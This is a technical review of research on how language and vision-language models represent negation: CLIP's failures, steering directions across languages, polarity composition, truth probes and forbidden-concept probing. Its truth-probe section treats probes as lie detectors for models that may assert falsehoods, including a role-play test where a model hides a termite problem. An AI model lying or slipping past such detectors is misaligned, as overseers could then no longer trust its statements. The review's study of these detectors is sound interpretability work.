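CLIP, an OpenAI model from 2021, has one encoder for images and another for text, and scores a caption by how similar its vector is to the image's. In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025), CLIP had to choose among four captions for each photograph, so guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. On one set of images, CLIP was right 82 per cent of the time when the correct caption described an object as present, but 3 per cent when it described one as absent. CLIP often chose captions that described objects in the picture as absent, as it would if it matched "cat" and ignored "not". Versions with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

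Alhamoud and colleagues also plotted the caption vectors along their main axes of variation. CLIP's vectors for affirmative and negated captions overlapped, while a text-only sentence encoder separated the two cleanly, with one axis for the object and another for negation. This separation is compatible with the high cosine similarities Cao measured.

An overlap along the main axes could also hide a difference elsewhere in CLIP's vectors, such as the one Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Similarity Is Not Logic*. Ranking images by their similarity to "a dog" and to "no dog" gave almost the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 across objects. But subtracting the vector for "X" from the vector for "not X" gave similar directions for different objects, with a cosine of 0.62.

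To see why this difference had so little effect, they split the text vector for "no X" into a part along the vector for "a X" and a remainder:

score = image · (part along "a X") + image · (remainder).

The full score ranked an image without the object above one with it only 12 per cent of the time. Ignoring "no" would give the same result, since CLIP ranks the image with the object higher 88 per cent of the time for "a X". The remainder alone got the order right 68 per cent of the time, and amplifying it raised the full score's accuracy to about 66 per cent. So CLIP's text encoder encodes the negation, but the rest of the similarity score mostly outweighs it.

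Amplifying the remainder didn't help with "neither A nor B". For that phrasing, the remainder ranked images correctly only 17 per cent of the time, so amplifying it strengthened the error.

### Why training favours topic

Contrastive training, used for CLIP and most embedding models, raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones. Mismatched texts usually differ in topic, so a model can do well on this objective without attending to "not". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objective separates texts with different content, whereas a statement and its negation have nearly the same content. Image captions also seldom mention what is absent. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a finding that at most 0.7 per cent of captions in pretraining data contain negation.

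One remedy is to add the missing comparisons to training. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training an encoder to keep "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school" while pushing "I will not go to school" away. Cao used a method that takes less compute, leaving the model unchanged and giving more weight to the dimensions that best distinguish negations from paraphrases. This improved performance on negation tasks, which is further evidence that the information was already in the vectors.

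Retraining a search model on negation can make it worse at ordinary search. Van den Elsen and colleagues trained one embedding model on NevIR and raised its score from 11 to 50 per cent, but its score on ordinary web queries fell to 0.06, where 1 means that a relevant document always comes first. Choosing an earlier checkpoint kept the web score at 0.20 and lowered the NevIR score by about one point. Of the four kinds of model they trained, only the cross-encoder also improved on a second benchmark, which has queries such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?"

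The gains for CLIP were narrow too. Training on Alhamoud and colleagues' data raised its multiple-choice accuracy on another set of images from 39 to 54 per cent. But when Alshehri and colleagues tested the resulting model on "no X", it ranked the image without X higher only 13 per cent of the time.

Generative models get a different training signal. "Not" changes which words are likely to follow, so pretraining penalises a model for ignoring it. The penalty evidently does not prevent every error, but it encourages the model to keep polarity in a usable form. Two studies from late 2026 looked for that form by testing whether the difference between a statement and its negation is consistent and whether changing it changes the output. They did not measure how far apart the two lie.

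### One direction for "not" in several languages

English puts "not" after the verb "is", French puts "ne" before the verb and "pas" after it, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a particle before the verb. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, asked whether models nonetheless represent negation the same way in these languages. They studied six open post-trained models while the models translated sentences.

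The researchers generated 350 sentence pairs in each language, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight" and "We will not finish the chapter tonight". They computed a negation direction from 150 pairs, using the activations at the negated word ("finish" in this example). They used 100 pairs to choose the layer and the strength of the intervention, and the last 100 for testing. No main verb or adjective appeared in more than one of these sets.

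During translation, they added a positive or negative multiple of the direction to the activations at every token of the source sentence. An intervention succeeded only if the translation changed polarity, stayed in the right language, kept the rest of its content and did not degenerate into repetition. They left out sentences whose polarity the model had already mistranslated. The table gives the success rates for adding and removing negation on the test sentences.

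| Model | English (added / removed, %) | French | Vietnamese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 86.9 / 77.0 | 82.0 / 99.0 | 65.0 / 81.8 | 85.0 / 95.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98.0 / 88.0 | 92.0 / 94.0 | 83.0 / 95.9 | 99.0 / 97.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.0 / 95.0 | 84.0 / 100.0 | 93.0 / 97.0 | 98.0 / 96.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.9 / 92.7 | 60.0 / 98.0 | 78.0 / 95.9 | 97.0 / 95.7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98.0 / 93.0 | 95.0 / 98.0 | 97.0 / 93.9 | 99.0 / 94.5 |
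| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.9 / 91.0 | 87.0 / 95.0 | 86.0 / 74.5 | 95.0 / 95.8 |

Random directions of the same length never added negation and removed it in at most 8 per cent of sentences. This small asymmetry makes sense because a disturbance can more easily make a model drop a word than insert the right one.

A direction found in one language usually worked in the others. Averaged over all pairs of different languages, success rates ranged from 80 to 95 per cent across the six models, both for adding and for removing negation. The weakest results mostly involved the French direction. It added negation to only 45 to 81 per cent of Vietnamese sentences, depending on the model, and in Llama it removed negation from only 43 per cent of English sentences. In the three models tested, the English direction also worked at least 85 per cent of the time in each of Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian,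 which the researchers had not used to find it.

The directions from different languages had cosines between 0.48 and 0.82. The raw cosines for two Gemma models were much higher, averaging about 0.96, mostly because of one dimension with very large values. Setting that dimension to zero reduced the average to about 0.65 and barely changed the effect of the interventions.

A single sparse autoencoder feature could control negation almost as well as the full direction. Nguyen and colleagues chose one feature in each of three models, using only English sentences. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, steering with that feature added or removed negation at least 91 per cent of the time in all four languages. Llama's feature worked less well in Vietnamese, where it removed negation from 57 per cent of sentences. Gemma's feature is active mainly on words like "not" and "pas", Llama's on other words in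 negated sentences, and Qwen's on both. These three were the best of the candidates they tried, most of which had little control over polarity.

Adding the negation direction once should roughly close the average gap between an affirmed sentence and its negated version. Nguyen and colleagues added it two, four or six times. At layer 4 of Gemma 3 4B, adding it twice produced negation in only 9 per cent of English sentences, while adding it four times did so in 97 per cent. At layer 10 of Qwen3.5 9B, adding it twice was enough for 95 per cent. The experiment shows that the direction controls polarity, but in some models only when the amount added is well beyond the normal range.

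Translation is also an easier task, because the model has to preserve the source's polarity but not work out what follows from it. This may be one reason the control looks so much more complete than in Yoon and colleagues' experiments, where removing a negation direction from Llama or Qwen rarely restored the original answer to a question. Nguyen and colleagues also intervened earlier in the network, on the source sentence itself.

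On 216 longer, more natural sentences, the English direction still removed negation at least 97 per cent of the time in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3.5 9B, and added it at least 84 per cent of the time. It was less reliable in Llama, with rates as low as 58 per cent for adding negation in Vietnamese. An AI judge scored these translations, and human checks suggest its scores were slightly too high.

### Matching events and multiplying signs

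Translating "not" is easier than reasoning with it. A model that reads "John did not visit Paris" and has to judge the claim "John visited Paris" must recognise that the two sentences are about the same event and contradict each other. If the claim were "John visited Rome", the "not" would be irrelevant and the claim would be undetermined.

Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, propose that models solve this task with two variables. Event matching, m, is 1 if the assumption and the claim have the same subject, verb and object, and 0 otherwise. Each sentence also has a polarity p, which is +1 if it affirms the event and −1 if it denies it. Relative polarity is the product of the two signs:

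ρ = p(assumption) × p(claim)

r = m × ρ

The answer is "true" if r = 1, "false" if r = −1 and "unknown" if r = 0. A denial followed by a matching denial gives (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the answer is "true". If there are several assumptions, the model adds their r values, and non-matching assumptions contribute nothing. The hypothesis covers cases where at most one assumption matches.

Doan and colleagues first checked whether seven open models behave this way. Only Qwen3-8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 3 12B passed all three tests. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B answered "true" to almost everything, which could reflect trouble with the answer format as much as with negation. The researchers then examined Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini in detail.

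When the events matched, Qwen answered correctly 100 per cent of the time and Phi 93 per cent. When they did not match, both answered "unknown" about 99 per cent of the time. In the third test, each prompt had one matching assumption and two irrelevant ones. Adding or removing "not" changed Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" 37 times as much in the matching assumption as in an irrelevant one, and Phi's 15 times as much. Both models therefore keep track of which event each "not" applies to.

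To look for the variables inside the models, Doan and colleagues used distributed alignment search. This method learns a small subspace of the activations, here with 64 dimensions, such that swapping the part of an activation inside it has the effect that changing the variable should have. If B holds the axes of the subspace, the intervention is

h′ = h(base) + B Bᵀ [h(source) − h(base)].

The base prompt supplies everything outside the subspace, and the source prompt supplies what is inside. The language model's own weights don't change.

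A swap could succeed by copying something else, such as the source prompt's answer, so the researchers added controls. In one, the source prompt reverses both polarities, which leaves ρ the same. Transferring ρ should then leave the answer unchanged, while transferring only the claim's polarity should reverse it. The table gives each subspace's accuracy on its hardest control at the best layer, measured at the end of the claim and just before the answer.

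| Variable | Qwen, end of claim (%) | Phi, end of claim (%) | Qwen, before answer (%) | Phi, before answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of claim | 88.1 | 77.0 | 13.3 | 52.4 |
| Polarity of assumption | 70.2 | 68.3 | 15.3 | 41.7 |
| Relative polarity, ρ | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.4 |
| Event matching, m | 90.7 | 88.4 | 62.9 | 68.9 |

The separate polarities are identifiable near the end of the claim but much less so by the time the model answers, while relative polarity stays almost fully identifiable. This is consistent with the model comparing the two signs and then passing on the result. But when the events match, ρ = 1 always means "true" and ρ = −1 always means "false", so the subspace could simply hold the model's decision, as Doan and colleagues acknowledge.

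They also changed both variables at once, inserting an m of 1 from one prompt and a ρ from another into prompts with no matching event, where the answer was "unknown". Qwen then gave the predicted "true" 98.5 per cent of the time and the predicted "false" 92.3 per cent. For Phi, the figures were 92.3 and 62.8 per cent. Inserting only one variable succeeded at most 12.5 per cent of the time, so the model combines what the two subspaces contain.

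The contents of the second subspace are less certain. When the researchers took ρ from a prompt without a matching event and copied it into a prompt with one, an opposite value reversed the answer more than 99 per cent of the time, as expected. But an identical value, which should have changed nothing, preserved the answer only 0.1 to 13.5 per cent of the time. The swap therefore disrupted the answer almost regardless of the value copied. The model may compute relative polarity only when events match, or represent it differently when they don't. This result also weakens the double intervention as evidence for the formula, because that experiment also took ρ from prompts without a match.

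When the events matched, the ρ subspace that Doan and colleagues learned from sentences with "did not" also worked at least 98 per cent of the time with "never", "it is not the case that" and even "failed to". They then tried 620 examples based on MNLI, a collection of more natural sentence pairs. Transferring ρ produced the exact predicted answer 82 to 83 per cent of the time in Qwen and 60 to 65 per cent in Phi. Qwen's own accuracy on these examples was 80 per cent, and Phi's was 55 per cent. Transferring m changed "unknown" into a definite answer only about 65 per cent of the time in both models, perhaps because natural sentences can describe the same event in different words.

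### Content plus polarity

The large content component and small polarity component described in the door example explain much of this, including why a similarity score can fail to reflect a negation that the text encoder has represented, and why the same shift in the representation can negate both sentences about chapters and sentences about prices.

A single sign, however, doesn't show which event is negated. "She said he did not leave" and "She did not say he left" contain the same events and one negation each, so a model needs a sign for each event and a way to keep the signs separate. Doan and colleagues' test with irrelevant assumptions suggests that two models can do this across separate short sentences. In their longer sentences, Nguyen and colleagues intervened only on the words of the main clause, so they chose the scope of the negation themselves and the direction did not have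 to encode it.

Quantifiers are harder to handle because they change the content as well as the sign. "No one visited Paris" rules out "John visited Paris", but the two sentences have different subjects, so Doan and colleagues' formula gives m = 0 and the answer "unknown". "Not everyone visited Paris" doesn't settle whether John did. Both quantified sentences are negative, but one negates "someone visited Paris" and the other negates "everyone visited Paris". CLIP's failure on "neither A nor B" may be a similar problem, since the phrase changed its text vector consistently but with the wrong effect.

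The evidence is mixed for negation without the word "not". The transfer to "failed to" and the features that Tariq and colleagues found for "fail" and "un-" are encouraging. Nguyen and colleagues noticed 44 cases in which a model translated a negated Chinese sentence with an English word like "unwilling" or "dissatisfied". Subtracting the negation direction reversed the meaning in 30 of them. This shows that the direction affects more than the output word "not", but not that it would respond to "unwilling" in the input, because the Chinese sentences contained an explicit negator. Petcu and colleagues found that models used for search handled "not" and "no" in the NevIR benchmark better than prefixes like "un-" or verbs like "refuse". In their own test data, exclusions with words like "besides" were even harder.

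## Why truth probes can reverse on negated statements

A truth probe is a classifier that labels a statement true or false using only a model's activations as it processes the statement. Researchers hope to use such probes as lie detectors, since a model may be lying if it asserts something the probe labels false. But a probe trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" can label new sentences of that kind almost perfectly and still label the true statement "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. In some layers, it gets nearly every negated statement wrong. A probe with no relevant information would be right half the time, so errors this consistent show that the probe is using relevant information.

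Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained one of the early truth probes, a small neural network, on affirmative statements only. Burns and colleagues (2022) developed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels and looks for a direction that puts a statement and its opposite far apart. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested both methods and found that they "fail to generalize in very basic ways". They used LLaMA 30B, according to a shorter version of the paper, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's probe failed on statements containing "not", and Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that it had learned some feature that matched truth in its training data but not outside it.

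They also argued that these methods would probably fail for conceptual reasons even if language models have beliefs. Better training sentences solve only part of that problem. Marks and Tegmark used simple, uncontroversial statements, but accept that their probes cannot distinguish "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

### What affirmative sentences can teach a probe

Marks and Tegmark suggest that the probe might have learned to detect close association, such as that between "Beijing" and "China", instead of truth. The table shows what happens to a probe that detects only association.

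| Statement | City and country belong together | Polarity | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | + | + | + |
| Paris is in Australia | − | + | − |
| Paris is not in France | + | − | − |
| Paris is not in Australia | − | − | + |

Association and truth have the same sign for the two affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements could learn either one, however much data it has. They have opposite signs for the negated statements, so a probe that learned association gets both of those statements wrong.

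Truth here is the product of association and polarity, the same multiplication of signs that Doan and colleagues proposed for judging a claim against an assumption. A linear probe can't multiply. Suppose the activations held association, a, and polarity, p, along separate directions and nothing else of use. The probe's score would be

w₁a + w₂p + b.

The first and last statements are true, so both need positive scores. Their scores add up to 2b, so b must be positive. The middle two are false and need negative scores, but these also add up to 2b, so b must be negative. No choice of weights can meet both conditions. If one linear probe does classify all four statements correctly, the model must already have combined association with polarity.

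A probe could also reverse on negated statements if it tracks how probable the text is rather than whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability LLaMA-2-70B gave to statements correlated with their truth at 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for Spanish translations, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for the negated versions. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which resembles the pull towards "frog" that Zhou and colleagues found after "not an amphibian".

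One test of whether truth probes merely detect probable text used other probes, trained on non-factual passages that ended in either the most likely or the hundredth most likely token. These probes did well on some datasets where true statements were also probable, but worse than chance on others where true statements were improbable. The models therefore encode something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

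Training probes on both affirmative and negated statements helps. When Marks and Tegmark added negated statements about cities to the affirmative ones, their probes became more accurate on other datasets, with the gain coming mainly from negated Spanish translations. Combining "x is larger than y" with "x is smaller than y" also helped, although neither kind of sentence resembles most of the test data. In both cases, adding the second set breaks the correlation between truth and some other feature.

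More accurate probes sometimes had less influence over the model. Marks and Tegmark added each probe's direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish translations and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated them like true statements. For difference-of-means directions, adding negated city statements to the probes' training data raised the score from 0.77 to 0.85 in LLaMA-2-13B and from 0.58 to 0.81 in the 70B model. But training on both kinds of number comparison instead of one lowered it from 0.71 to 0.26 in the 13B model, even though it made the probes more accurate on the same translation statements. Marks and Tegmark had no explanation for this.

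### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered a geometric account of the failure. They took affirmative and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical symbols and animals, and recorded LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's activations at the final full stop. They worked at layer 12, where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to their scatter. They approximated each activation as

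activation ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P.

Here μ is the average activation for statements with that topic and polarity, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both polarities. Among affirmative statements, t_P also points towards the true ones, but among negated statements it points towards the false ones. Both vectors were fitted by least squares.

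For statements about cities, τ·p is the "belong together" column of the table above. The direction t_P therefore behaves like a direction for close association, although Bürger and colleagues call it a polarity-sensitive truth direction. When they left one topic out of training and tested on it, t_G classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately, while t_P classified the affirmative statements well but misclassified almost every negated one.

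The formula also predicts when an ordinary probe will reverse. Setting p to +1 shows that true and false affirmative statements differ along t_G + t_P, and setting it to −1 shows that negated ones differ along t_G − t_P. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along the first of these. How well it does on negated statements depends on the dot product of the two:

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

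If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe still works to some extent on negated statements, but if t_P is longer, it reverses on them. If they have equal lengths, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones, which is roughly what Bürger and colleagues saw at layer 12.

After differences between topics were removed and the data averaged, a single direction explained about 60 per cent of the variation for affirmative statements. Negated statements added a second direction, but sentences joined with "and" or "or" did not add a third of comparable size.

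They then built a lie detector from t_G and a separate direction for polarity, which shifts the threshold between true and false. On unseen topics it was 93.9 per cent accurate, no better than logistic regression at 94.5 per cent, since both were trained on negated statements. In role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem from a buyer, the detector correctly classified 95 per cent of LLaMA3-8B-Instruct's unambiguous replies, compared with 79 per cent for logistic regression. There were only 104 of these replies. Training on negated statements therefore seems to be enough for similar sentences, while separating the two directions may help with less similar text.

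Neither result shows that t_G is a basic feature of the model. A reader of the Alignment Forum post *Truth is Universal* asked whether t_G might be a combination of other features, in which case a probe could fail on new kinds of text. The author agreed that the experiments could not rule this out, but cited the role-playing results as evidence that the direction generalises to a very different setting.

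### The reversal disappears in later layers

Layer 12 was an unusual layer to examine. Marks and Tegmark had already plotted statements about cities at several layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis from false to true for negated statements pointed the opposite way to the axis for affirmative ones. The two axes then rotated to right angles, and in later layers they lined up. This sequence follows from the dot product above if t_G starts out shorter than t_P and ends up longer.

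In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested truth probes at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false statement scores higher than every true one. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both.

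Poulis and colleagues also fitted t_G and t_P at each layer and measured how much of the truth-related variation each explained. At layer 7, t_P explained about 0.38 of it and t_G about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P, whose share was falling. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing and is not a universal property of truth directions. The probes stop reversing at about the depth where t_G's share reaches t_P's, which supports this conclusion.

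Their description of the early layers is less convincing. They say that early probes mainly capture sentence polarity, but a probe that detected only polarity could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones, since all affirmative statements have the same polarity. Association fits better because it explains both the near-perfect scores on affirmative statements and the near-perfect reversal on negated ones.

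Truth directions depend on the prompt as well as the layer. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to those for the bare statement. With the question but without "Answer:", they stayed close to the original directions. Putting an irrelevant phrase before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the directions, but less. Some of the difference therefore comes from taking activations where the model is about to answer, and a probe trained on bare statements may not transfer to that position.

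### Is the fault in the probe or the model?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, dispute the conclusion Levinstein and Herrmann drew from the failures. They trained four kinds of probe, three linear and one nonlinear, on affirmative statements about each of six topics, and tested them on the negated versions. In Llama-2-7B, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in the post-trained version of the 70B model. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the model, and that simple probes suffice when a model represents truth consistently.

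They also checked that the probes weren't creating the pattern themselves. Probes of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 1.0 on statements about animals. When they replaced the model's weights with random ones, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.58.

The trend across models is suggestive, but the test was lenient because any AUROC above 0.5 counted as success. Bao and colleagues also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they chose layer 12, close to where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P evenly matched in the post-trained version, so the failure on two topics could easily reflect the choice of layer. In Llama-2-7B, true and false statements separated clearly for only one of the six topics, so the model may have had little consistent truth information for any probe to find.

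A probe trained only on affirmative statements can fit its labels by tracking either truth or association, so Levinstein and Herrmann were right to distrust such probes. Which one it tracks depends on how strongly each is represented, and that varies with the model and the layer. A good result on negated statements is evidence that the model represents truth and that the probe tracks it, while a poor result could be due to either the probe or the model.

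### Decodable truth and wrong answers

None of these probe results establishes what a model will say when someone asks it whether a negated statement is true. Laubrock's comparison of probes and answers, mentioned earlier, tests this directly. For each statement in 748 pairs of true and false negated statements about cities, he took the difference between the log-probabilities of the answers "True" and "False". He then calculated the sensitivity d′ as

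d′ = √2 · z(AUROC),

where z converts a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A d′ of 1 means that a true statement gets a stronger preference for "True" than a false one about 76 per cent of the time. Probes reached the ceiling of 4.54 in all six base models, so the table gives only the answers, starting with the base model that did worst.

| Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | Final model |
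|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | – | 3.46 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 | 3.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | – | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | – | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.77 | 3.80 |

Supervised fine-tuning is the first stage of post-training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. The dashes mark models whose developers did not release a checkpoint from that stage. The results for the Gemma base models are less reliable than the rest, because those models rarely answered with either word.

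The OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "False" to almost everything. This bias doesn't affect d′, because it shifts the preference for every statement by the same amount, so it can't explain Apertus's negative score. That score means a true negated statement got a stronger preference for "True" than a false one only about 27 per cent of the time. Ignorance of geography can't explain the score either, since both models scored at or near the maximum on affirmative statements about cities. Post-training corrected these answers. It helped much less with statements about miscellaneous facts, where most base models already used most of the information a probe could find.

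Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of negated statements but used it incorrectly. The probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because he trained and tested these probes only on negated statements, which are true when the city and country don't belong together. A probe could get the maximum score by detecting whether they belong together and reversing the label, even if the model had never combined that information with "not".

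Laubrock's other probe, which is more informative, was trained on affirmative statements and applied to negated ones. It reversed in both base models, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus, but not after supervised fine-tuning, when the scores were +0.69 and +3.05. The reversal suggests that association dominated in the base models. They could still have had a general truth direction, since by the earlier formula t_G could be present but shorter than t_P. Laubrock thinks the base models' answers may also have followed association, though he did not test this statement by statement.

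This complicates lie detection. On negated statements, the Apertus base model's answers and the output of a probe trained on affirmative statements were both reversed. Their agreement would look like honesty, but it would not show whether the answers were right.

### Failing to represent and failing to read out

A model can get a negated statement wrong because it never combines the fact with the "not", or because it combines them but doesn't use the result in its answer. Probes trained only on negated statements can't tell these cases apart, but copying parts of the repaired model into the base model can help distinguish them.

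Laubrock first joined the lower layers of the base model to the upper layers of the fine-tuned one, a method called model stitching. In both OLMo 2 and Apertus, the answers stayed good when the first 8 of 32 layers came from the base model, but the improvement from fine-tuning disappeared when the first 16 did. Supervised fine-tuning had therefore fixed the answers mainly through layers 9 to 16, well before the last step of choosing a word. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which also has 32 layers, t_G overtakes t_P in roughly the same region. That may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if models usually combine facts with negation in those layers.

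He then copied activations from the fine-tuned model into the base model at particular tokens, one layer at a time. In OLMo 2, copying only the statement's activations at layer 12 achieved 82 per cent of the repair, even though all the later layers were the base model's. Those layers could evidently use a negated statement once it was well encoded, so the original problem looks much more like the base model encoding negated statements poorly than failing to read them out.

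In Apertus, by contrast, activations for the statement accounted for at most 23 per cent of the repair, while those for the words after it, the instruction to answer and the cue "Answer:", accounted for 96 per cent at layer 10. This is closer to a failure of readout, but it is not conclusive, because by that layer the later positions already contain information from the statement and could be where the model combines the fact with the "not".

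The prompt had asked whether the statement was true before presenting it, so fine-tuning might have changed how OLMo 2 handled the task rather than how it encoded negation. Laubrock therefore repeated the experiment with the statement first, so that the question could not affect the statement's activations. The base models did even worse, with a d′ of −0.14 for OLMo 2 and −2.13 for Apertus, but the statement's activations still accounted for up to 75 per cent of OLMo 2's repair. In OLMo 2 at least, supervised fine-tuning changed how the model encodes a negated statement before any question appears.

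The two Gemma models fell between these cases. From about the middle of the network onward, the activations at positions after the statement produced the whole repair, as in the other two models. In earlier layers, the statement's own activations produced up to 19 per cent of the repair in the 4B model and up to 45 per cent in the 12B model.

Practice at judging statements is one plausible cause of the repair. Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false among the 939,344 conversations in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data, and estimated that Apertus's data had about 2,300. He did not retrain the models without these examples, so the evidence is circumstantial. Post-training is also not always necessary. The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged negated statements perfectly, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse. Laubrock attributes the base models' performance to instruction-like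 text in their pretraining data.

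## What happens when a prompt forbids a concept

In a 1987 experiment, the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues asked people to say their thoughts aloud while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they thought of one. The bear kept coming to mind. When the researchers then asked them to think of white bears, they did so more often than people who had been asked to from the start.

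People told not to think of a white bear often think of it anyway, an effect called ironic rebound. The usual explanation is that they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of the bear, and the checking brings it to mind. Researchers have looked for the effect in language models because the instruction "do not mention white bears" also puts the words "white bears" in the prompt. The analogy is loose because the human rebound was clearest after the ban had ended, while the experiments on models leave the ban in the prompt throughout.

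The weak version of the claim is that a forbidden concept stays recoverable, meaning that a probe detects it more strongly than if the prompt had never raised it. The strong version is that forbidding a concept makes it more active than mentioning it. If f is a probe's score, the two claims are

f(forbidden) > f(absent) and f(forbidden) > f(mentioned).

Neither determines what the model will write. Testing whether a ban makes the model more likely to use the word requires a different baseline, in which the prompt gives no instruction about the word.

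### Probing for the white bear

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tested both claims on 17 concepts, including white bears, knives, passwords and self-harm. They started with 136 prompts such as "Describe an arctic environment." They either left each prompt unchanged or added one of four instructions: a request to include the concept, a ban that named it ("Do not mention white bear"), a ban that described it instead ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), or a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers.

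For each concept and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to tell texts about the concept from similar texts without it. On held-out examples, the probes for Llama-3.1-8B had an average AUROC between 0.86 and 0.92, depending on which tokens they read. The table gives the mean probe scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, at the layer where the direct ban raised the score most.

| Tokens read | Layer | Absent | Forbidden | Forbidden by description | Mentioned |
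|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those naming the concept | 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Average over all tokens | 1 | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Last token only | 3 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

The results clearly support the weak claim. The apparent support for the strong claim, which is greatest in the last row, probably comes from the layout of the prompts. The ban ends with "white bear", whereas the request to include the concept ends with "in the description". In early layers, the activation at the last token depends heavily on the words just before it. This would also explain why the request scored no higher there than a prompt that left the concept out. The ban is also shorter than the request, so the concept's name makes up more of the average in the second row.

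Deeper in the network the order reverses. On the tokens naming the concept, the score at layer 8 was 0.82 for a forbidden concept and 0.88 for a mentioned one, and at the last layer it was 0.85 and 0.87. Ramnauth and Scassellati summarise the overall pattern as

f(mentioned) > f(forbidden) ≫ f(absent)

and accept that this doesn't support the strong claim.

### Is the probe just reading the word?

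The prompt that forbids white bears contains the words "white bear", so a probe could detect the concept even if the ban had no effect. This seems to explain much of the result. At layer 0, before any attention or MLP block has run, the probe already scored 0.80 on the tokens naming the concept, whether the prompt forbade the concept or asked for it.

The ban by description never names the concept, and was meant to rule out word overlap between prompt and concept as the explanation. Averaged over layers, the score in Llama was 0.14 with the concept absent, 0.55 with the ban by description and 0.77 with a mention. In the same order, the scores were 0.09, 0.46 and 0.55 in Mistral-7B, and 0.13, 0.54 and 0.71 in Gemma-7B-IT. Ramnauth and Scassellati conclude that word overlap cannot be the whole explanation.

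This result is not decisive, because "white", "mammal" and "arctic" already suggest a white bear. In Mistral, the ban by description had its largest effect at layer 0, where the average activation reflects only which tokens the prompt contains. In Llama, the effect peaked at layer 1. The probes may therefore be detecting related vocabulary, at least in early layers. Isolating the effect of the ban would require a prompt that gave the same description but asked the model to include it, and none of the five conditions did this. The control shows that the concept can be recovered without its exact name, but not that forbidding the concept helps to keep it active.

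Ramnauth and Scassellati also looked for traces of the concept in Llama's text, since a model told to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives might still write about chopping boards. The similarity between the text and the concept averaged 0.275 with no added instruction, 0.284 with the direct ban and 0.395 with a request to include the concept. The small rise under the ban was statistically significant, but a ban on an unrelated concept raised the average further, to 0.299, so the forbidden concept itself probably didn't cause the rise.

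The researchers report that explicit mentions fell from 10 per cent with no added instruction to zero under the direct ban. However, they had excluded outputs that broke the ban, so the rate had to be zero. They kept 375 of 408 outputs. If all 33 excluded outputs named the concept, the real rate was about 8 per cent, only slightly lower than with no added instruction.

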